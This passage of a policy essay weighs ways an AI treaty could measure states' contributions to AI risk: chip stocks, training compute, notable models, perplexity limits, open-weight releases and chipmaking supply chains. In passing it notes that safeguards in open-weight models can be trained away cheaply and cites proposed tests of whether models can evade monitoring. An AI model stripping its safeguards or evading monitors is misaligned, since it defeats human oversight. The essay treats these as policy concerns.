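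Smuggling could raise China's share a lot. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If Chinese companies openly own about a million of the world's 20 million, adding the median raises China's share from 5% to about 8%, and adding the low or high estimate raises it to 6% or 13%. The evidence is indirect. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The estimates exclude rented computing because Epoch AI counts only chips and servers that physically entered China.

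The customs-based figures, which Epoch introduced in October 2026, include the chips China makes for itself. They are probably the best guide to where compute is, but they can't show who uses it.

Data centres would be easier to count than training runs or chips, but the count would be a much worse measure. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China. Germany ranks above China because the list counts a small server building the same as a campus with 100,000 AI chips.

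### How the allocation rule changes a country's score

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear, although they are two of the largest users of compute in the world. This makes little difference to national totals when the developer and the cloud company are both American, but it matters a lot when a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia from an American company. Counting by owner assigns those chips to the United States, counting by location assigns them to Malaysia, and neither method assigns them to China.

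Training compute is also hard to assign to countries, since researchers in several countries may work on one model. Stanford HAI's count of notable models credits a model to every country where an author's institution is based, so one model can count two or three times. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the writer Dror Poleg divides each model's training compute equally among its countries so that national shares add up to 100%. By this method, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models.

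Suppose, using invented figures, that companies worldwide train three frontier models in a year. An American company trains one at home with 60 units of compute. It develops a second with its London office and trains it in the United Arab Emirates with 30 units. A Chinese company trains the third at home with 10 units.

| Rule | United States | Britain | UAE | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every author's country | 69% | 23% | 0% | 8% |
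| Equal split among authors' countries | 75% | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Developer's headquarters | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Location of the data centre | 60% | 0% | 30% | 10% |

Britain's share ranges from zero to almost a quarter depending on the counting method, even though nobody disputes the facts about the three models. An equal split ignores who did the work, so Britain would still get 15% even if 49 of the second model's 50 authors worked in California.

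### A ranking that counted data centres nobody had built

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, shows how badly a national count can go wrong. It ranks countries by their total "AI computer power", using 746 clusters from Epoch's dataset. The United States is first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million, and China seventh with 400,000, behind India.

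These numbers cannot be correct for 2025. The Emirates' figure alone is higher than either Stanford's or Epoch's later total for the whole world's compute at the end of that year. TRG's figures for its ten countries add up to about 79 million, roughly four times Epoch's world total.

TRG's article does not mention planned sites, but Epoch's dataset leaves little doubt that TRG counted them. It lists these Emirati entries, all of them marked "Planned":

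| Planned site | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 | 20 million | 2030 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 1,000 | 2.5 million | 2029 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 1 | 200 | 250,000 | 2026 |
| G42 and Microsoft, Ajman | 100 | 55,000 | 2025 |
| Total | 6,300 | 22.8 million | |

TRG gives the Emirates 6,400 megawatts and 23.1 million H100-equivalents, so the planned sites account for nearly all of the score. TRG also counted some of these sites more than once. Stargate UAE is part of the Abu Dhabi campus, and Stargate's first phase is part of its second, so the same 200 megawatts appear three times. Epoch calls the figure of 20 million H100-equivalents for the campus a very rough estimate that it based on the advertised power supply and completion date.

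TRG could have caught the mistake by checking its total for the Emirates against its own article, which says the country has about 188,000 AI chips. To reach that total, each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s, but Epoch rates the newest Nvidia chips in the dataset at about two and a half. The American total of 39.7 million H100-equivalents has the same flaw. TRG could hardly have reached it without counting a rumoured Meta campus of 20 million, which Epoch had marked "Unlikely".

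China ranked low in TRG's count because outsiders know little about what its companies intend to build. Federal Reserve staff charted planned clusters separately from existing ones, and left China out of the chart of planned clusters for lack of information. In TRG's ranking, a press release could add millions of H100-equivalents to a country's total, so countries that kept their plans quiet ranked lower. China had 15% of the cluster performance that Epoch knew of in May 2025, but only 0.5% of TRG's ten-country total. A treaty that divided costs in proportion to TRG's scores would have charged the United Arab Emirates almost 60 times as much as China, mainly because of a campus due in 2030.

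A drafter can prevent this error by counting only operating sites, each of them once. The date of the figures also matters. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's compute stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so a year-old figure could show less than a third of a country's true total.

### Whether more compute means more risk

Even a perfect count would be useful only if countries with more compute usually added more risk, and there is a decent case that they do. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips, a large building and a lot of metered electricity. When OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch converted this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending was broadly similar. An inspectorate would also have few companies to deal with, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC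 makes almost every leading AI chip and five companies own most of the stock.

Compute also affects what models can do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) treats growth in compute, for training runs and for research generally, as a crucial ingredient in AI progress. If the most capable models are the most dangerous, and building them takes the most compute, then measuring compute should identify the countries that contribute most to the risk.

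A country's share of the world's chips is only a rough measure of its AI capability. Chinese companies openly own about 5% of the world's compute, but Stanford HAI counts 30 notable models from China in 2025 and 50 from the United States. Epoch names the leading Chinese laboratories among developers that compete globally with fewer resources. China's share of chips probably understates its share of capability, even after accounting for smuggling.

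Costs are also falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the slower rate, a task that cost a dollar would cost little more than a cent two years later. The rate also varies with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models, and cites earlier work in which they fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

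These are the costs of running a model, and the compute needed to train one may fall at a different rate. Prices can also drop because sellers accept thinner margins. But Epoch estimates that AI chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so cheaper hardware explains little of the fall. Much of the rest probably comes from smaller models and better methods. Stanford HAI points to Olmo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion parameters and matches Grok 4, with 3 trillion, on several benchmarks. That doesn't make the two equal in general, but it shows that some abilities now depend much less on model size.

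Suppose the compute needed to train a model with some dangerous ability falls by 90% each year. A developer who needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would need 10²⁴ in 2028. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could complete that training run in a month. Far more countries have 1,000 H100s than have a frontier laboratory.

The fall in the compute needed for a given capability distorts comparisons between countries less within a single year. If every developer gets the same capability from a unit of compute, that rate cancels out of the national shares, just as the climate constant k cancelled out of countries' shares of warming. The rate doesn't cancel if some developers are more efficient than others, or if drafters add up compute from different years. Drafters who add across years also have to decide whether old compute should still count.

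Another problem is that most AI compute probably isn't used for frontier models. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and that the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. The rest went to uses such as second-tier language models, image generators, robotics, biology, and recommender systems, which choose what appears in feeds like Instagram's. Outside estimates suggest that recommender systems used about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. A stock count includes that compute in the American score.

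I would not call a chip that ranks videos a contribution to catastrophic risk, even if it could later be used for frontier AI, and a state with millions of such chips would have good reason to object to counting them. The case for counting them is that the stock measures potential, and owners can move chips from one use to another quickly. Meta shifted its priorities sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic, which gave a rival laboratory a large amount of compute without anyone making a new chip. Frontier developers may also come to use most of the world's compute. In an illustration of Epoch's, if the two largest developers have 20% of the world's compute and keep growing by a third more than the world does each year, they will use about 80% within five years.

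Compute spent on safety raises a state's measured contribution to risk just as compute spent on training does. If laboratories in two states each train a model with 100 units of compute, and one spends another 10 testing its model for dangerous behaviour, that laboratory's state scores 110 and the other scores 100. Risk-weighted compute permits would try to correct for this, but they need evidence about safety practice as well as chips.

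Drafters could avoid much of the trouble by counting only training runs above a threshold. Suppose companies in one state carry out ten runs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and a company in another carries out a single run of 2 × 10²⁶. The totals are equal, but with a threshold of 10²⁶ only the second state's run counts. That is the right result if the danger comes from frontier models, and the threshold also excludes most recommender systems and small scientific models. But it gives up the main advantage of counting chips, because an inspector would need information from the developer, or records of how the chips were used, to tell one large run from many small ones. Developers could also split their runs to stay under the threshold.

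Another option is to count only the compute that frontier developers use, whoever owns it. Epoch began publishing such estimates in autumn 2026. The first estimates cover only American developers and are especially uncertain for Google DeepMind and Meta, because Google and Meta use the same chips for other work.

A fixed threshold would also need adjusting as training becomes more efficient. Drafters could multiply each run by an index of progress since a base year:

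adjusted compute = FLOP × gᵗ

Here g is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the number of years since the base year. Choosing g is difficult. If drafters used the two rates for mathematics problems, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years after the base year would count as about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP on one set of problems and 10²⁶ on the other. Whether the run exceeded a threshold of 10²⁷ would depend on which set they chose.

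## Counting frontier models and open-weight releases

Instead of counting inputs like chips and training runs, a treaty could count the models that developers produce, measure how capable those models are, or count the models whose parameters are published for anyone to download. All three measures are more closely related to harm than compute is, but somebody has to decide which models to count and how much weight to give each one.

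### Which models count, and for which country

Most national counts of AI models are based on one database, described in Epoch AI's *Records*. The database has over 3,700 entries, and Epoch's staff have marked about 30% of them as notable. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, or a training cost above both a million dollars and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date. A model can also qualify if it is the best in the world at a task of genuine interest, if it is historically significant, or if the staff judge it equally important. The citation threshold is 1,000 on another Epoch AI page.

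None of these criteria concerns danger, so a model that forecasts the weather can qualify as easily as one that writes attack code. The criteria may also favour some countries over others. Epoch AI dropped the notability requirement when it studied the growth of training compute in China, explaining that Chinese models "have been less likely to be notable historically".

Sources also differ in how they assign models to countries. Stanford HAI uses the authors' countries, while Epoch uses the organisation's country and labels organisations with ties to several countries "Multinational". Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) lists "Multinational" as a separate entry alongside 17 actual places. If a treaty body copied this practice, no state would have duties for the models in that category.

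Stanford HAI's list for 2025 has 50 American models, 30 Chinese, five South Korean, and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. OpenAI alone released 19, more than twice the nine from outside the United States and China.

These numbers change after publication. Bett (2025), in *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024*, gave first figures for 2024 of 40 notable models for the United States and 15 for China. A year later, Stanford HAI reported 50 and 30 for 2025 and said both countries had released fewer than in 2024. The 2024 totals must therefore have risen above 50 and 30, and Stanford HAI warns that Epoch keeps adding older models. China's 2024 total must have more than doubled, so a treaty body that assigned duties using the first count in spring 2025 would have missed more than half of China's models.

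Even a complete count would give a weak model the same weight as a strong one. OpenAI's 19 releases add 19 to the American score, whether they are new generations or small updates. If a company put a year of progress into a single release, that release would add only one. A model that a company uses only internally may add nothing, because outsiders may not know that it exists.

A drafter could count only frontier models, which Epoch has defined as either the top five or the top ten models by training compute at the time of release. Both definitions depend on compute, which no longer reliably shows which models are strongest. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Grok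 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier. A treaty that counted only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

A drafter could instead define the frontier by test results. American developers have built every model that has led Epoch AI's capability index since 2023, and Chinese models have followed an average of seven months behind, with a gap of four to 14 months. Counting only record-holders would therefore assign 100% of frontier models to the United States and none to China, even though a Chinese model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous if an American company built a similar one seven months earlier. Counting every model within a year of the record would include most of the leading Chinese ones, but the choice of a year would be arbitrary.

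### Scoring ability

A measure could avoid the all-or-nothing problem by giving each model a score. Epoch's capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

result = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit below scores 27%, and a model two units above scores 88%. Epoch fits the capabilities and difficulties to all the known results, then rescales them so that OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

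OpenAI prefers a measure that needs no benchmarks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has three tokens. Just before each one, the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The perplexity is

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

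On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict an enormous amount of text, and that the techniques developers add later mostly harness it. He published the losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. He also proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published an essay calling for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The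 Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they also suggested perplexity as the measure.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but he objected to using it as the basis for a limit. His best evidence is about OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

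| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Developers measure perplexity before that phase, so it doesn't reflect the gain. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is stronger. Kaplan also worries that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model capable.

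Perplexity can miss much of the progress between models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same on OpenAI's chart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took 19 open-weight models from January 2025 to July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A measure based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed about half of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the strongest closed models.

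Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing such a token, yet the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but Larsen et al. expect harder cases, where a company changes how it splits text into tokens or trains on something other than predicting the next one, and nobody can say for certain whether it is cheating. They still support the proposal because they want AI development to slow down and think companies could amend a flawed standard later.

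That may be a good argument for a limit, but it doesn't carry over to a measure of contribution. A company can keep to a limit by following its own curve, but a treaty body ranking states would have to compare companies, and at present each one measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan says that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can be compared. Ivanov showed that a common test is feasible by running all 19 models on the same nine datasets and correcting for differences in how they split text. He could do this because anyone can download those models, whereas somebody would have to test closed models inside the company.

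Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measurements: a capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors placed inside companies would check these measurements. The evasion tests and the estimate of research speedup would track the risk of losing control of AI much more closely than any count of models does.

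### Why scores cannot be summed by country

Even if a treaty body had a reliable capability score for every model, the sum of each state's scores would mean very little.

Suppose developers in state A have two models that score 130 each, and a developer in state B has one that scores 155. Adding the scores gives state A 260 points and state B 155. But the zero of the index is arbitrary. If Epoch had set the scale 120 points lower, the same models would score 10, 10 and 35, and state B would lead 35 to 20.

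*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how researchers measure AI, compares a capability index such as Epoch's to degrees Celsius: 2°C is warmer than 1°C but not twice as warm. Unlike a degree, which is always roughly the same amount of heat, a point on the index isn't always the same amount of ability. The size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve in Epoch's formula. Epoch chose that curve by convention, and other curves also fit the data. The order of the models is mostly reliable, but the distances between them are not. Loss does have a natural zero, at perfect prediction, but lower loss is better, so adding up losses would give a state a higher total for releasing bad models.

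A drafter can still use the order of the scores. A treaty could rank states by their best model, count each state's models above an agreed score, or measure how many months each state is behind the leader, which at least has a real unit. These measures are good enough to place states in tiers, but they don't give percentages for dividing costs.

### Open-weight releases as emissions

Open-weight releases are the closest thing to emissions that an AI treaty might count. Copies cross borders within hours, and nobody can recall them. A model published in 2024 is still available in 2026, so a treaty body could keep a running total of each state's releases, as climate accountants do with carbon dioxide.

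A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming however much other countries have emitted, but a model that is no better than those already public gives an attacker very little. The relevant quantity is therefore the marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk with it minus the risk without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the models already public create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. A developer in state A publishes a stronger model, and the chance rises to 1.5%. A month later, a developer in state B publishes an equally strong one, and the chance stays at 1.5%. State A's release has a marginal risk of half a percentage point and state B's has none, although the models are equally dangerous. A running total of releases would treat the two states equally, while a marginal measure would reward state B for waiting a month.

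Open-weight models also have uses that make people safer. A security team can run one on its own servers to find flaws in its software before an attacker does. Researchers can study the parameters directly, which they cannot do with a closed model. A release could even lower the total risk, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions, which adds to warming. The danger from an old model can also fade as people fix the weaknesses it can find.

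The marginal risk of an open-weight release is also lower if a closed model can already do the same things, because some attackers could have paid for access to the closed model or tricked it into helping. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The gap may be growing. Ivanov's figures are 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models and 16.6 for the frontier as a whole. If both rates continued, open-weight models would fall behind by a little over two more months each year.

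A six-month lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some time to prepare, since they can use the closed model first. After that, anyone may be able to use the same capabilities without a company monitoring their use.

### What happens to safeguards after release

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Signatories of the Paris Declaration acknowledged this danger. A drafter estimating the risk of an open-weight model should therefore assume that somebody will remove its safeguards.

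Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. The result was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI was already selling access to, and at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. This helped persuade the company to release the models. The test is a good example of measuring marginal risk, but its result applies only to the models available that summer.

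Some safeguards last longer. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data so that it never learned the material. The model withstood 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it. But it could still use such information when a user supplied it, so the method wouldn't stop an attacker who had the right documents.

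Defenders of open release say that it keeps a few companies from controlling a technology everyone will depend on. This matters a lot to governments that have no frontier developer and do not want to rent all their AI from companies in California. Defenders also say that critics have predicted disasters from open models for years without pointing to one. Critics answer that a mistake with an open model cannot be undone, and that the absence of disasters from weak models is poor evidence that strong ones are safe.

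The two sides disagree mainly about the baseline. If each release raises the yearly chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point over the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, even though ten releases raise the chance by a full point. A measure based on marginal risk would attribute a tenth of a point to each developer. That seems right, but it would require the treaty body to detect changes that small, which it almost certainly couldn't do.

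### Dividing responsibility for a modified model

Suppose a laboratory in one state publishes a model with safeguards, and a programmer in another state removes them and publishes the new version. The model adds 2 units of risk with the safeguards and 10 without them. How much should each state's score rise?

| Rule | Original developer's state | Modifier's state |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer answers for everything foreseeable | 10 | 0 |
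| Each answers for what it added, in order | 2 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 4 |

The Shapley value gives the modifier less than half because the modifier could have done nothing without the original model. The first rule gives developers a reason to build safeguards that last, or to keep the most dangerous models closed. The second gives them little reason to do either, since it always assigns the risk from stripped versions to someone else. If removing safeguards is as easy as it seems, the first rule is probably the most accurate for whole states, because some programmer was going to do it. The modifier should still be responsible for anything unexpected, such as training a general model on pathogen data that the developer had left out.

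The European Union already has a rule for this, though it applies to companies rather than states. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's legal duties for the modification if it used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A threshold like that covers a company that largely retrains a model, but not the programmer in the example, who could manage with far less than 1% of the original compute.

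Hosts are a third group. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the website where most developers publish open-weight models, and cloud companies run those models for paying customers. Deleting a model from a website slows its spread but doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. A cloud company can do more by refusing service to a user attempting something dangerous. It would be odd to count every Chinese model on Hugging Face toward the United States' contribution, but a host adds some risk if it keeps a plainly dangerous version online after a warning.

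A treaty body would also need to know which models derive from which. Epoch names a base model for 19% of the entries in its database. The database omits most of the thousands of modified versions that hobbyists publish.

### How the choice changes the ranking

Closed access was the most common way of releasing a notable model in 2025. Stanford HAI counts 45 of 95 that developers offered only or mainly through an interface to their own servers, with unrestricted open weights in second place. The leading American companies keep their strongest models closed, while many of the leading Chinese ones publish theirs. The two countries therefore change places depending on what the measure counts:

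| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Models that have led Epoch's capability index since 2023 | All | None |
| Best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | Behind | First |
| Share of downloads from Hugging Face, year to August 2025 | About 16% | About 17% |

The last row comes from a count by researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions. Individuals and community groups, many with no obvious nationality, accounted for much of the rest of the downloads. Downloads are a weak measure of risk because a company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times and an attacker needs only one copy. People also download small models that fit on a laptop far more often than the large ones that could do serious harm.

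If a treaty combined the two measures into one score, the ranking could depend on how much weight each received. Suppose the United States has 80% of a frontier score and 40% of an open-weight score, and China has the rest of each. The United States then ranks first unless the open-weight score makes up more than three quarters of the total, in which case China does. Nobody has a way to work out the correct weight from evidence, so the two governments would have to negotiate it, and each would already know whether it wanted a weight above or below three quarters.

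## States that supply chips and chipmaking equipment

Taiwan and the Netherlands score close to zero on every measure described so far, because neither has a frontier developer and few of the world's AI chips end up in either. But almost no frontier model would exist without Taiwanese factories and the Dutch machines inside them. A drafter who wanted to account for this would have to count the states that supply compute as well as those that use it.

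### Five states and one chip

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip but doesn't make it. It sends the design to a factory, where lithography machines use light to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. Other machines coat, etch and clean the wafer between exposures. A packaging plant then mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy.

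| Step | Leading state | Share | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Nvidia over 60% of compute, Google and Amazon much of the rest | Huawei (China) |
| Most advanced lithography | Netherlands | 100% (ASML) | None |
| Fabrication of leading AI chips | Taiwan | Almost all (TSMC) | Samsung and Intel, on a much smaller scale |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | About 80% (SK Hynix and Samsung) | Micron (United States) |
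| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating | Japan | About 90% | A few small producers |

The figures for design and fabrication come from Stanford HAI. Those for memory and photoresist are rough industry estimates from 2025. Japanese companies also make close to a third of the world's chipmaking equipment.

Lithography is the only step with no substitute supplier. Only ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (13.5 nanometres), which prints much finer lines than the previous generation's 193-nanometre light. The machines are only partly Dutch, since the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors and an ASML subsidiary in California makes the light source. Samsung and Intel can fabricate advanced chips, but they would need years to replace TSMC's output. High-bandwidth memory has three large suppliers in two countries. Design is the easiest step to replace, because several companies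 can do it, but nearly all of them are American.

China shows how much AI compute a country can produce without these suppliers. Its factories can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so they print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

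### From the coal mine to the chip factory

Climate researchers have already assigned emissions to the countries that supply fossil fuels. *The Supply Chain of CO2 Emissions* (Davis, Peters and Caldeira, 2011) assigned the same emissions in three ways: to the countries that extracted the fuel, to those that burned it, and to those that consumed the goods made with it. The model used 2004 trade data for 57 industries and 112 countries, according to The Conversation. Fuels traded across borders accounted for 37% of global carbon dioxide emissions that year, so assigning emissions to the country that extracted the fuel instead of the one that burned it would move that share to different countries.

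When responsibility is reassigned from producers to consumers, a state's imports can offset much of the change from its exports. In 2022, 18.7% of global carbon dioxide emissions came from making goods and services that countries at one level of development sold to countries at another, according to *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024). But counting emissions where goods and services were consumed, rather than where they were produced, raised the most developed group's total by only 3.7% of global emissions. Trade in AI chips would not balance out in this way, because Taiwan exports nearly all of the AI chips it makes.

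The table below follows one tonne of carbon dioxide and one chip. An Australian mine sells coal to a Chinese steelworks, which emits the tonne while making a girder for Britain. A Taiwanese factory makes the chip from an American design, using Dutch machines and Japanese materials. The chip is fitted with Korean memory and runs a model in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates for customers in Brazil.

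| Rule | One tonne of CO₂ | One chip |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Australia 1 | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea and Japan 1 each |
| Activity | China 1 | United Arab Emirates 1 |
| Consumption | Britain 1 | Brazil 1 |
| All three added together | 3 | 7 |

Davis and his co-authors avoided double counting by keeping three separate inventories, each of which adds up to the world total. A drafter who added the inventories together to hold both suppliers and users responsible would count each tonne three times. For chips, the supply rule double counts even by itself, because five states supplied something the chip needed, whereas the coal came from one mine.

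One remedy is to count a single step of the supply chain, but the choice of step then determines which state gets most of the supply score. That state is the United States for design, Taiwan for fabrication, and the Netherlands for advanced lithography.

Another method divides responsibility for each chip according to how much of its price each state's firms keep. For example, a chip might sell for $30,000, of which the American designer keeps $22,000, the Korean memory maker $4,000, the Taiwanese factory $3,000, and the Dutch and Japanese suppliers $500 each. The United States would answer for 73% of the chip and the Netherlands for less than 2%, although nobody could have made it without Dutch machines. This resembles income-based accounting, one of four perspectives in *Mitigating CO2 emissions associated with digital economy sectors*. It shows who profits but is a poor guide to whose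 withdrawal would matter most. The same paper uses a "betweenness-based" perspective, which measures the share of a supply chain's emissions that passes through a sector in the middle. By that standard Taiwan would probably rank first. None of these methods settles how to divide the risk between suppliers and the developer, which is a question about joint causes.

Lithography machines also have no real counterpart in the fossil-fuel accounts. Davis and his co-authors traced emissions back only as far as the mine and attributed none to the country that built the excavators. A lithography machine can work for well over a decade, and it prints phone chips as well as AI chips. If ASML sold one to TSMC in 2020, a treaty body would have to decide how much of the machine to count toward the Netherlands' contribution, and whether to count it in 2020 or in each year the machine prints AI chips.

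The best argument for counting at the start of the supply chain is administrative. Davis and colleagues point out that relatively few parties extract and refine fuel, so regulating fuel at that stage might be cheapest and leave the fewest opportunities for leakage. Chip production is even more concentrated. Davis and colleagues also expected that under a single, unavoidable global carbon price, every party along the chain would try to be the one that collected it. Treaty duties, by contrast, would cost states money, so each state in the chip supply chain would presumably argue for counting at another state's step.

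### Legal grounds for holding suppliers responsible

Lawyers who want to hold a supplier responsible usually start with complicity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and would itself have acted wrongfully by committing it. The Commission's commentary adds that the state must intend to facilitate the act and must contribute significantly to it. The articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

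Article 16 fits an ordinary chip sale poorly. The seller is a company, although a government acts itself when it grants an export licence. The article requires a wrongful act by a state, but the buyer is usually a company too. Training a model is not in itself unlawful, and nobody knows at the time of the sale what the model will do.

Article 16 works much better when the buyer is a government than when it is a private developer. It could apply, for example, if a supplier state knowingly equips an agency that is preparing to attack another country's power grid. If a government breaches its duty of due diligence by letting a reckless developer operate without supervision, that is also a wrongful act by a state. A supplier state that knows of the breach and keeps licensing chips to the developer helps it train models, but it is doubtful that the chips help the government fail to regulate.

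The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, avoids these difficulties by placing duties on the exporting state. Article 6 prohibits a government from authorising a transfer if it knows the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 doesn't apply, Article 7 requires the government to assess whether the arms could contribute to serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime, and whether safeguards could reduce the risk. The government must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains. These duties apply whether the recipient is an army or a private company, and before any harm has occurred. The treaty also covers parts and components, but only those for conventional weapons, so it does not cover AI chips.

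A Dutch case shows that this kind of duty can affect a supplier of parts. In February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel, because it found a clear risk that Israel would use them in serious violations of humanitarian law. The Supreme Court held in October 2025 that the decision belonged to the government, but told ministers to reassess the licence.

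An AI treaty could copy the structure of Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty. Before licensing a large shipment of chips, the exporting state would check whether the buyer tests its models, protects their parameters from theft and admits inspectors. Copying Article 7 would also copy its weaknesses. Each exporter judges its own sales, and the treaty does not define the "overriding" risk that requires an exporter to refuse one. The United States signed the treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it. Article 7 is a good precedent for giving duties to enabling states, but it does not help measure their contributions, because a state can comply sale by sale without anyone calculating its share of a global total.

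Climate law barely covered fuel suppliers until recently. Bouwer, Shapovalova and Fermeglia note in *Towards a Principle-Based Framework for an Equitable Global Fossil Fuel Phase-Out* (2026) that neither the climate convention nor the Paris Agreement directly requires states to produce less fossil fuel. Governments agreed at the 2021 climate conference to speed up the phase-down of coal power. The 2023 outcome referred to fossil fuels collectively, but the 2024 outcome did not mention them.

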